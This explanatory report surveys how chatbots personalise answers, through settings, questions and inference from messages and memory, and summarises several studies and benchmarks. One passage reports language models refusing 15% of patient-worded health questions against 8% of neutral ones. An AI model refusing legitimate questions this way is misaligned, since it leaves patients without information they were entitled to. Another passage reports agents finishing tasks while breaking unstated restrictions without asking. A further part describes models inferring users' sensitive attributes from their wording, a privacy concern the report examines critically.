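# Explicit and implicit personalisation of chatbots: privacy, user effort and the anticipation of needs

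## How a chatbot learns about its user

The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* defines personalisation as the features of an AI system that adapt to a user's preferences, behaviour, history or context. To adapt its answers to a user, a chatbot needs information about that person, which it can ask for or infer.

A user might paste an echocardiogram (heart ultrasound) report into a chatbot and ask what an ejection fraction of 45% means. (The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat; 45% is somewhat below normal.) A nurse may want the clinical category, the cut-offs and the usual follow-up. A patient who has opened the report alone at night probably wants to know first whether this is an emergency, then what the number means and what to ask the doctor. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From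 Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026) notes that patients often open laboratory results in online portals and that many struggle to interpret them. According to *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* (2026), the terminology in echocardiography reports limits patients' understanding and adds to their anxiety before the consultation.

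A chatbot can ask the user directly whether a test result is their own or whether they work in health care. For *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google Research (2025) built a chatbot that asks for context, because people with a health question often do not know which details matter. In a blinded comparison, 130 people took their own health questions to this chatbot and to an ordinary version of the same model, in random order. They rated the chatbot that asked for context as more helpful and better tailored to their concerns.

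A chatbot can also infer who is asking from the wording of a question. "LVEF 45, was 58 last year, follow-up interval?" probably comes from a professional, and "it says 45% and I can't stop looking it up" probably does not. Language models already react to such differences. In *Who's Asking?*, Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025) took 5,107 questions about recovery from opioid addiction and had a model rewrite each as a patient, a relative or a practitioner might put it, without a label such as "I am a patient". They then gave the questions to five language models and compared the answers with those to a neutral version. Questions in a patient's wording drew answers with 15% less guidance on average, 15% more emotional support and much simpler language. With a practitioner's wording, the amount of guidance hardly changed, but emotional support fell by 9% and readability by 15%. Some of this may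 be what a frightened reader wants, but it is harder to defend the models' refusal to answer 15% of the patient versions when they refused only 8% of the neutral ones.

*Explicit personalisation* adapts a chatbot to preferences or facts that the user states on purpose, in settings, answers to questions or ratings. *Implicit personalisation* adapts it to preferences or traits that the system infers from the user's words or behaviour. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates implicit personalisation with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, for whom the answer is brown, while "colour" would suggest a user who means a black and white ball.

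They also give a formal test. Let B be the user's background and Y the chatbot's answer. Implicit personalisation takes place if there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁)).

Here P is the probability distribution over possible answers, and "do" means that an experimenter sets the background instead of observing it. In 2024 Jin and colleagues judged that research into the inner workings of language models could not yet locate a model's inference about the user and set it directly. They therefore rewrote questions in the style of a different background, kept the meaning the same, and checked whether the answers differed by more than chance. The definition does not require a stored profile or any intention by the developer, so a chatbot can personalise implicitly in response to a user's first message.

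### From signal to answer

A chatbot follows the same process whether it asks for information about the user or infers it. It collects a signal, interprets it, stores or discards the result, applies it and produces an answer. The user then reacts to that answer.

A chatbot can collect more than the text of a user's messages. An *interaction signal* is anything a system can record about how a user converses, including corrections, message length, typing speed and *response time*, which in this report means the time the user takes to reply. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these signals from historical data, the facts and records that a system holds before the conversation starts. Historical data give the system a general picture of the user. Interaction signals are evidence of what the user wants now, and the patient with the heart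 scan may want something quite different today from what they wanted yesterday.

The two methods differ most at the second step, interpretation. An answer such as "I'm a nurse" needs little interpretation, but a slow reply needs a lot, since the user may be anxious, typing on a phone or busy with something else. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) describes stated preferences as precise but sparse, because users are reluctant to give them, cannot put them into words or are unaware of them. It adds that indirect signals are useful only once a system has learned from data what they indicate.

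A separate program may do the interpretation and write a *user profile*, a stored or temporary description of the user. The language model may also do it internally, with no written profile. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) uses 2,500 artificial dialogues in which users disclose their gender, race and social class, and reports that these attributes could be read from the model's internal activity with high precision.

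Researchers disagree about what such readings prove. In an earlier experiment of this kind, Chen and colleagues (2024) recovered users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's internals with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier given only the words and letter sequences of the same conversations is about as accurate, at 0.92 to 0.98. The high accuracy therefore does not establish that the model has an internal picture of its user, though it may have one. The result is hardly reassuring for users' privacy, because the wording of those conversations was enough to reveal the attributes.

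The system then either keeps or discards the result. Within one conversation, the developer usually sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, back to the model with each new one. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), compares this to sticky notes and longer-term storage to a filing cabinet. *Memory* is the product feature that keeps information about a user from one conversation to the next. Without it, a chatbot starts afresh each time, but the provider may still hold the logs (Sampson and Bogen, 2025).

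ChatGPT's memory was mostly explicit at first and has become much more implicit. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version, in April 2024, depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a July trip to Singapore. A year later, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes memories without a request. The version introduced in June 2026 also revises memories as time passes, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, says the feature can draw on past chats, saved memories, standing instructions from the user, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

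The system most often uses its information about a user by adding it to the *prompt*, the text that the model receives before it writes. When the nurse types one line, the model may receive that line together with a note that the user works in cardiology and prefers short answers. Developers can also adjust the model by further training, which Sampson and Bogen say they mostly do for whole groups of users or subject areas. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method between these two. Its system converts what a user has written about themselves into a string of numbers, learns a second string from the user's feedback, and feeds both to the model with the request. Someone with no record gets a generic string in place of the learned one, which is one way to handle a *cold start*, when a system has no history to infer from.

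Xu and colleagues write the whole arrangement as a policy,

π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ, pᵤ),

in which the system's action a at step t depends on the current situation s, on the context h that it has built up, and on p, its representation of the preferences of user u. The user's reaction then changes p, and the process starts again. This is how a profile improves. It could also be how a mistake takes hold: a nurse whom the system takes for a patient gets elementary answers, asks follow-up questions about them, and thereby supplies more evidence for the wrong guess.

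### Stated, noticed and kept

The words "explicit" and "implicit" tend to combine three separate questions: whether the user stated a fact, whether the user knows that the system recorded it, and whether the system keeps it. A nurse who mentions her job in a temporary ChatGPT conversation has stated it, but OpenAI does not create a memory from it. If she mentions it in an ordinary conversation, the system may remember it without being asked. A system could also estimate her typing speed, use it to shorten one reply and then discard it. In that case, she would not have stated her typing speed and probably would not have noticed the estimate, and the system would not keep it in a profile.

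Sampson and Bogen distinguish data that users provide from data that systems infer, and ask separately whether users are aware of the personalisation. The Future of Privacy Forum separates provided and inferred data less clearly. It lists memories built from earlier conversations as an example of inferred information, although such a memory may be only a sentence the user typed.

Even when a company provides tools for checking what a chatbot has learned, users get only a partial picture. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers and, under some answers, the sources that shaped them, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave details out and that the sources may not show every factor. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact without deleting the original, so users could easily assume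 that the fact is gone.

A "like" button gives a chatbot both explicit and implicit information about its user. *HumAIne-Chatbot* (Makridis, Fragiadakis and colleagues, 2025) counts likes as explicit feedback, whereas *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* treats the preferences contained in feedback as implicit. A like is explicit in that the user deliberately rates one answer. But a patient who likes an answer about her heart scan has not said whether she liked its brevity, its tone or the good news, so any general preference that a system draws from her likes is an inference.

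A fact mentioned in passing is harder to classify as explicit or implicit. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. OpenAI also classes "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference. The user stated where they live, but the system inferred that they would want local suggestions. Such remarks fall under implicit personalisation when the system decides by itself that they matter for a later request. The same words would count as explicit if the user had typed them into a settings page or in reply to a question.

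A user can express the same preference explicitly or implicitly. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) instructed a model to turn stated preferences into conversations of about five turns, in which the user conveys them only through responses and shared experiences. The preferences had to keep the same strength and scope.

### The claim under test

HumAIne is a chatbot that asks the user two or three questions before a session and also uses signals such as typing speed. In their paper on it, Makridis and colleagues give the usual argument for learning about users by inference. They write that explicit personalisation works to some extent but "presents privacy challenges and requires ongoing user effort", and that researchers proposed implicit personalisation to overcome these issues. They say the implicit approach still falls short, particularly at anticipating what users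 need and at adjusting the depth of answers in real time when the context is complex.

Here Makridis and colleagues are summarising earlier research by others. They did not set out to test it, and their own experiment, which used simulated users, did not measure privacy. Researchers may have proposed inference as a remedy for lost privacy, but that does not show that it works. There is reason to doubt it, since Sampson and Bogen observe that every technique they describe, except relying on what users enter into the current context, involves some storing, accessing and analysing of data about users or their behaviour. The claim about effort seems stronger, because users save time when they have no questions to answer, but the net saving depends on how often the system guesses wrong and who has to correct it.

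Researchers can test the claim with four measures. The first is *accuracy*, which is how often, or how closely, the system's picture of the user matches the truth. For a category such as nurse or patient, it is the share of correct guesses. For a quantity such as anxiety on a five-point scale, researchers often report the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the predicted and true values. An error of 1 means the system is off by one point on average. An accurate picture of the user does not guarantee a suitable answer. Tailored health information often works better than generic information, but *ReLay* (2026) notes that it remains unclear which personal characteristics are worth tailoring to. One review it cites found up to nine categories of candidate characteristics.

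*User effort* is the time, attention and typing a user spends helping the chatbot understand them, including answering questions and correcting a wrong profile. *Privacy exposure* is what a method lets the provider, or anyone else who obtains the data, learn about the user, whether or not harm follows. A guess that the patient is anxious therefore counts as exposure even if she never finds out about it, and so do the recordings it was based on.

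*Timeliness* is whether the system adapts while the adaptation is still useful. A chatbot may correctly recognise that a patient is frightened, but if this takes ten messages, she will already have read its answers in a clinical tone.

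## Asking users what they want

A chatbot can ask for preferences through permanent settings, questions before a session, a choice between sample answers, or questions during a conversation. These methods differ mainly in how early the user has to know what they want.

### Settings, forms and sample answers

Settings require users to decide what they want earlier than other methods do. According to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT users can write custom instructions about what the chatbot should know about them and how it should respond. They can also pick a "base style and tone" from a menu, and OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further menus for turning warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji up or down. A nurse could write once that she works in cardiology and wants short answers, and the system would normally add this to the prompt in later conversations.

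These layers can conflict. OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious and professional replies, or an instruction in the conversation may override the chosen personality. A new personality applies to existing chats, but OpenAI says that changed custom instructions apply only to future ones. An edited setting may therefore seem to have no effect for several reasons. A more basic weakness is that users choose settings before they know what they will ask. The nurse's request for short answers would still apply when she asks about her father's scan.

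In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot on GPT-4.1 with eight personality sliders, each running from 1 to 5. Because the model could not use the sliders directly, the system sent it their current values with every user message, along with a written description of the behaviour each value stood for.

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, bypassed the prompt. They first collected answers suited to people who want luxury and answers suited to people on a budget. They then looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that best separated the two groups. While the model writes, the system adds this direction to its activity:

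h ← h + d · v.

Here h is the internal activity at a given layer, v is the direction from budget to luxury, and d is the strength that the slider sets. A negative d pushes the answer towards budget options. The developer needs access to the model's internals to use this method, and setting d too high makes the text worse.

Answering questions before a session takes a little less foresight, since the user knows that a conversation is about to start. The user picks favourites or rates a few examples, and the system turns the answers into a first profile. Microsoft, in its design guidance for AI products, treats such questions as a fallback for a cold start, when other ways of learning about a new user have failed. It advises developers to ask for the minimum and to let people skip the questions or stop partway, and it warns that the questions distract users from what they came to do. HumAIne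 roughly follows this advice by asking two or three questions. But a form gives everybody the same questions before anyone knows what the request will be.

Some people recognise a good answer more easily than they can describe one. One version of Bo and colleagues' chatbot showed the user two answers to the same practice question, written at opposite ends of a scale from −100 (budget) to 100 (luxury). If the user slightly preferred the luxury answer, the system moved the budget answer halfway towards it, from −100 to 0, and showed a new pair. After two or three rounds, it settled on the midpoint between the last two values.

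With so few choices, one mistake has a large effect on the result. One participant ended at −75, a strong preference for cheap gifts, and then spent the conversation asking for diamond studs and designer brands. Under the halving rule, choosing the cheaper answer twice produces −75, and the first choice alone rules out every setting above 0. Bo and colleagues suspect that more rounds would have helped, but they had limited time with each participant.

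A chatbot can wait to ask users what they want until the middle of a conversation, when it has already seen the request. The user answers in their own words, and the model reads the exchange before writing its next reply, so the developer needs neither a settings page nor a stored profile. However, the chatbot may not ask, or it may annoy the user with a question whose answer makes no difference to its reply.

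### Choosing the next question

*Preference elicitation* means choosing and asking questions in order to learn a user's preferences. Its usual starting point is a list of the types of user the system might be talking to, with a probability for each. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the system is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of type i and the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when the system is sure. With four equally likely types it is 2 bits, which means that two yes-or-no questions could identify the type if each halved the possibilities.

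The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

IG = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer).

Suppose someone asks about an echocardiogram, and the system assigns equal probability to the person being a nurse, a medical student, the patient or a relative of the patient. Four equally likely types give 2 bits of entropy. The question "Do you work or study in health care?" separates the nurse and the student from the patient and the relative. Either answer leaves two equally likely types, or 1 bit of entropy, so the information gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

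The question "Is this your own result?" separates the patient from the other three of four equally likely types of user. A yes, with probability 1/4, identifies the patient and leaves no uncertainty. A no, with probability 3/4, leaves three types and log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585, or about 1.19 bits, so the answer removes about 0.81 of the initial 2 bits. These figures assume that everyone answers correctly. If one answer in ten is wrong, the gain falls to about 0.41 bits, compared with about 0.53 bits for a question that splits the types evenly.

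By this measure the system should ask about health care first. But a more informative question is not always more useful. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) value a question by how much it should improve the final result. In the echocardiogram example, a standard explanation might suit the nurse, the student and the relative, while only the patient needs a different one. A chatbot that gave the standard explanation without asking anything would then satisfy three users in four.

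Asking about health care does not improve on that. When the user says no, the chatbot still has to guess between the patient and the relative, so it still satisfies three users in four overall. Asking whose result it is lets the chatbot satisfy every user, a gain of 25 percentage points, even though that question is worth only 0.81 bits and the health care question is worth 1 bit.

To calculate either quantity, a system has to know which preferences tend to go together. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, learn this beforehand from complete preference profiles. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often want worked examples as well. In one version of the method, the system updates its beliefs about a new user's type after each answer with Bayes' rule:

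P(type | answers) ∝ P(type) × P(answers | type).

One answer changes the system's estimate of preferences it has not asked about. Bose and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated users who ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. The system first asks both whether they want a conversational tone. It then asks the user who strongly does about humour, and the user who strongly does not about formal definitions. After five questions, it has found all three of each user's preferences. A language model that had learned by trial and error to ask questions asked both users the same five, and found one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

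Bose and colleagues scored the final answers from 0, for a generic answer, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Over four sets of problems, their method scored between 77 and 87, and the model trained by trial and error scored between 55 and 76. A system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences scored between 72 and 82, so five well-chosen questions added only four to six points. Choosing the questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question per user. The users were simulated and had fixed preferences, and real users would answer less consistently.

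### How often models ask

In most chatbots, the language model decides whether to ask a question and what to ask, without calculating information gain. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do this in travel planning. A simulated user says only that they need, for instance, a flight and a hotel. When the model asks about a relevant preference, the user reveals it indirectly. Someone who wants a direct flight, for example, might say that they keep a tight schedule. If the model fails to elicit a preference for several turns, the user volunteers one. The model has up to 20 turns to search a mock database and recommend one option for each part of the trip.

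Qian and colleagues ran eleven models on 471 such scenarios. Claude 4 Sonnet's questions uncovered the most user preferences, but still only 26% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B's uncovered 8%. On average, the models' recommendations met all of a user's wishes about 20% of the time. Allowing more turns did not reliably help, because long conversations often became repetitive or drifted off topic.

In a second setting, the models could recommend several options for each part of the trip. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 out of 1, while the share of preferences revealed in its conversations fell from 27% to 15%. It scored higher because it covered more possibilities, even though it knew less about the user. A chatbot can similarly seem attentive to a user it knows little about by offering a long list of suggestions.

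In *PrefDisco* (2025), Li, Bose and colleagues told 21 models to find out how a simulated user wanted a problem explained, then answer it. The models could take five turns but asked only about 1.4 questions on average. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and problem set, the resulting answers suited the user less well than answers with no attempt at personalisation. Models that asked more questions generally did better, but forcing models to ask more worsened their results on mathematics and science problems.

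Personalisation also made the models less accurate in this test. They solved 65.2% of the problems under ordinary conditions and 60.1% when they first had to discover the user's preferences. Most of this drop occurred even without asking, since accuracy was 61.8% when the models were given the full list of preferences.

The models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier. Tests from 2026 suggest that the problem persists, partly because models often don't act on the ambiguities they notice. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%. When the same models simply had to answer, none asked a clarifying question in more than about 5% of cases. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it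 may be smaller than it looks, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. These models were also fairly old, and included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Newer models vary widely in how often they ask users for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three of them on simulated office tasks that lacked some information, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, after they had already acted on many assumptions.

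The most recent of these tests, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), took 48 computer tasks and made six further versions of each, in which the goal, the context or a restriction was ambiguous or missing. It ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and tools). The models asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. The developer who builds the software around a model therefore partly determines how often the chatbot asks.

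The tasks with a missing restriction are the most instructive for personalisation. The models finished 77.5% of them, about the same as with complete instructions (77.0%), but broke the unstated restriction every time they finished. A missing goal tends to stop the work, and Huang and colleagues estimate that the questions the models asked could have raised success on such tasks by 24 percentage points, compared with only 3 for a missing restriction. An unstated preference about tone or depth is probably like a missing restriction, because a chatbot can give a frightened patient a clinical answer without meeting any obstacle that would lead it to ask.

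Developers can train models to ask better questions. M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of images, hid up to 15 details from a model and rewarded it for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. After training, a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, up from 27.7%. Training made almost no difference when the model could not ask questions, so the improvement came from its questions rather than better guesses.

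The gains from training also carried over to people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants tried to recreate a series of pictures by describing them to an image generator and answering the model's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered fewer questions (2.81 per picture against 4.90) and came closer to the original, although the questions and answers were longer. The participants could look at the target picture throughout, which makes this an easier case than planning a holiday, where users have no such picture to consult.

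Learning when to stop asking questions proved harder. When M R and colleagues let the trained models decide how much to ask, the models stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Other training methods target this decision directly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for the information each question gains and, separately, for asking when the request is ambiguous. *When and What to Ask* (2026) converts ordinary question sets into conversations in which a simulated user reveals only what the model explicitly asks for. Despite such work, *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying questions as still scarce in practice.

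### When a stated preference misleads

Users can give misleading answers even to good questions, partly because many preferences are relative, as Bo and colleagues emphasise. A person who moves a slider towards luxury is in effect estimating how much more they care about luxury than other people do, which few have any reason to know. Written requests have the same problem. A user on a low income who writes "I want to treat myself!" may get a list of Michelin-starred restaurants.

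Bo and colleagues asked 14 people to rate their own preferences and then try four versions of the chatbot on tasks such as choosing a gift or planning a trip. One was an ordinary chatbot, one had a slider, one used pairs of sample answers, and one inferred the strength of the preference from the user's messages. For the last three, they compared the person's earlier rating with the strength of preference each version recorded, on a scale from −100 to 100. This was where the person first set the slider, the result of the rounds of sample answers, or the value inferred by the end of the conversation.

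| How the system set the strength | Same direction as the earlier rating | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 86% | 27.8 |
| Sample answers | 86% | 41.4 |
| Inference from messages | 57% | 50.1 |

The slider came closest to matching participants' earlier ratings, but two of the 14 people who used it still chose a setting that contradicted their own rating. It is unclear whether the setting or the rating was wrong. Bo and colleagues treated the rating as correct, but it was also a stated preference, and many participants said they wanted something different during the task. With 14 people, each person also accounts for 7 percentage points.

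The order is different for the chatbot's replies. Their content matched users' ratings more closely in the version with sample answers (a correlation of 0.59) than in the one with the slider (0.46). One participant suggested that a person and an AI system may understand the same word differently, and that examples avoid this problem. For instance, a setting of 40% luxury means little to a user who hasn't seen a gift that matches it.

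Preferences can also form while the user is talking to the chatbot. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues gave 60 people three conversations, about stress before a deadline, a nightmare, and leading a difficult team. Participants set the eight personality sliders before each conversation and could then change one after every turn. In the stress conversation, 63% experimented as they went along, often raising the settings. In the nightmare conversation, 63% moved them back and forth, for instance starting high and lowering them after seeing the replies. In the leadership conversation, about half left them mostly alone.

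The researchers invited people to play with the sliders, so some of these changes may reflect curiosity more than a change of mind. But participants also had trouble predicting what their choices would do. One found it "hard to imagine what the outcome of all sliders together could be", and others asked for ready-made personalities as a starting point. If users cannot predict what a setting will do, their first choice is partly a guess.

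People's final settings depended on the conversation. They wanted a helpful chatbot in all three, but most of them also wanted depth and engagement when talking about the nightmare, and mainly helpfulness and courtesy when talking about the team. People also differed within the same conversation. In the one about stress, 47% of participants ended with a lively, engaged partner, while 38% preferred a calm assistant that scored low on almost everything except helpfulness.

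The same person may want opposite things on different days. Li and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants precise medical terminology while she studies for an exam and plain language when she has a medical emergency. If she had stored the first preference as a permanent setting, she would have to remember to change it during the emergency. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study disagreed about how long a chatbot should keep what they had told it. One did not want a request from a month ago to influence today's conversation, while another said that using the chatbot without lasting preferences was like chatting to a barista they had never met.

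## Inferring preferences from what users write

When a chatbot infers preferences, users do not have to know in advance what they want or put it into words. The chatbot has to find their preferences in text they wrote for another purpose. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email that happens to reveal what they like to eat.

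### From messages to a profile

A language model builds a profile from a conversation by picking out clues, inferring what the user is like, updating that inference as more messages arrive and adapting its answers to it. For example, a user might ask what an ejection fraction of 45% means and add, "Very simple please, no numbers, nothing scary." The basic question, the request for plain words and the hint of fear all suggest a worried patient with little medical knowledge. A system with memory might record that this user prefers short, gentle explanations.

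The user then writes that their dad understood the explanation and wants to know whether he can still drive. So the scan is the father's, and the plain words were for him. The system should move both facts to a description of the father and treat the user's own preferences as unknown. In a third message, the user asks, "for my own information", whether the cardiologist is likely to raise the dose of the father's beta blocker. This suggests that the user has medical training, so the answer can be technical, but anything meant for the father should stay plain.

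The wrong guess did not spoil the first answer, because the user had said how that answer should look. But if the system stored the guess, it can spoil later answers. A month later, the same user might ask about heart failure drugs for her work and get a soothing reply that gives no doses.

Recent models still infer too much from limited evidence. *FinPerMA* (2026) tested seven models on 2,994 questions about 276 invented people, where each wrong answer corresponded to a particular mistake. The most common mistake was to answer as if the person had no history, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also unusually prone to inferring too much from a single signal.

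One safeguard is to require repeated evidence, as *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did in building profiles of 200 test users from anonymised social media records. A model proposed up to three possible preferences for an action such as a like or a long view. Each deliberate action that supported a preference counted for one point, and each indirect sign for half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit, while a short-term interest needed 3.

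Those thresholds suit records with more than 4,000 events per person, and few people give a chatbot that much data. Repetition also doesn't solve the problem of the father's scan, because a daughter who asks for simple explanations on his behalf every week provides plenty of evidence about him rather than herself.

### Preferences hidden in everyday tasks

PersonaMem-v2 is a large test of this kind of inference, with 1,000 simulated users and more than 20,000 preferences. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate the data and turned each preference into a conversation of two to six turns, in which the user asks for help with, for example, a translation or a medical question. They joined each user's conversations into a history of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A longer version adds unrelated coding and mathematics conversations to reach 128,000 tokens.

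At the end of the history, the user asks a new question. The model either chooses among four reasonable answers, only one of which suits this user, or writes its own. Jiang and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer without the history or that failed other checks, and kept about 30%.

They tested six OpenAI models, including GPT-5-Chat and o4-mini, and put the accuracy of the leading ones at 37 to 48%. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The averages across all the models differ a good deal by type of preference:

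| Type of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 40.1% (± 2.7) |
| Changes over time | 35.4% (± 10.5) |
| The user's own | 42.1% (± 4.9) |
| Someone else's | 17.5% (± 11.7) |
| Fits a stereotype of the user | 48.9% (± 5.7) |
| Neutral | 41.6% (± 3.3) |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% (± 5.0) |

The gap between stable and changing preferences is smaller than the spread in the results for changing ones, so it may not mean much. The figure for other people's preferences, which covers cases such as a user pasting in a message that somebody else wrote, is below chance. The models probably detected the preference in these cases but attributed it to the wrong person, as in the example of the father's scan. However, the spread is wide here too, and some of the results may have been close to chance.

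The results on stereotypes suggest that some apparent knowledge of the user is knowledge of similar people. Jiang and colleagues sorted the preferences by showing a model each one alone, asking what sort of person would hold it, and checking whether the guess resembled the actual user. The tested models did best on preferences where the guess matched the user. A profile built this way will therefore tend to serve unusual people worst, although they have the most to gain from personalisation.

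Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is interpretation, more than the length of the history. When they cut the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations, accuracy did not improve significantly. Models that reason before answering, such as GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, did best.

*Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a user who asks for an indulgent dessert after saying either "I'm lactose intolerant and avoid dairy entirely" or only that a salad fitted their dietary needs and the other options didn't. Three existing memory systems chose a suitable dish after the first remark, but all three chose one with dairy after the second. The second remark was in the history, but it shares no words with the request, and the system has to infer that the rejected options all contained dairy.

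The length of a user's history may still matter. The conversations that Jiang and colleagues removed were about code and mathematics, which a model can easily recognise as irrelevant to someone's taste in food. A year of real conversations would be harder to sort. The method proposed in *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* scored 62.9% on the shorter histories and 51.9% on the longer ones.

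Training helps with interpretation. In one of Jiang and colleagues' methods, a model reads the history in pieces and rewrites a short summary after each:

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁).

Here C is the new piece (at most 5,000 tokens), M is the memory (at most 2,048 tokens), and f is the language model. The model answers using only the final memory. It writes the memory before it is given the question, so it has to keep whatever is likely to matter. One such memory recorded that a user likes outdoor activities in spring but avoids grassy or flower-filled places because of a mild pollen allergy. A person can read and correct a memory like this.

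After training on 18,000 examples, a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 55.2% on the multiple-choice questions with this method. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% when given the full 32,000 tokens. The training examples came from the same process as the test, though with different users, so part of the gain may come from learning how these artificial users reveal their preferences.

Later systems without special training have not scored much higher on the same test. *Memory Tax* (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a fifth of the histories and reports scores between 42 and 49% for four ways of managing memory. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reports 49.6% for the older GPT-4.1-mini using only a search of the history for relevant passages. This setup placed third among seven systems.

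*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs a comparable test on stronger 2026 models, using real people's diaries instead of chats. Its 42 participants logged their meals, work, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. 54 models then tried to predict their answers. The researchers filled gaps in the logs with artificial events, which make up about half of the final records. Without these events, accuracy fell by 2 to 11 points in the four models they checked.

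With the full log, the models averaged 47.2%, and the best reached 55.0%. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2%, but only when it also had a profile of the person and a vague summary of what their survey answers revealed, which an ordinary chatbot would not have. With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%, about ten points above guessing. General knowledge of people therefore accounts for more than two-fifths of the full-log models' advantage over guessing. A perfect score may be unrealistic, since people asked the same 100 questions twice would probably change some of their answers.

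### Guessing a user's background and knowledge

A system can infer who the user is and use that to predict what they might want, rather than looking for preferences directly. *IP-Dialog* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users who both ask for exciting weekend activities. One has previously asked about reading glasses and bifocals, which suggests an older adult, and the other has asked when Santa is coming, which suggests a child. A chatbot that ignores this history might recommend a nightclub to both.

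GPT-4o generated all 1,000 items in the test, which involved no real users. The test covers 12 attributes, including age, income, health and personality traits, and ten tasks, such as recommending a product or predicting what the user will do. For each relevant attribute, GPT-4o wrote one exchange that hinted at it, then checked and rewrote the exchange until the hint came through, so the hints are clearer than those in most real conversations.

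Peng and colleagues tested six models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 49.9 out of 100, against 13.5 for random answers, but this average combines several kinds of score, so it does not mean that half the answers were right. The yes-or-no tasks are easier to interpret. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a user would do something, such as attend a basketball game, 67.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It scored 76.8% when advising users whether they should do something.

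The order in which a model reasons also mattered. Peng and colleagues compared five sets of instructions, from answering at once to inferring every attribute first. The best results came from deciding which attributes mattered to the question, inferring only those, and then answering. For a question about exercise, the model might need to infer age and health but not income. This method also gives the system less reason to guess at sensitive facts it does not need.

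GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human annotators, both at inferring attributes and at the tasks. This is weaker evidence of insight into people because GPT-4o had also written the answer key, and there were no actual users to settle disagreements between the annotators and the key. Training on 10,790 further examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 38.1 to 55.2, ahead of every other model. But when Peng and colleagues left yes-or-no tasks out of the training, the model's accuracy at advising on decisions fell to 8.6%, because it kept answering in the formats it had learned.

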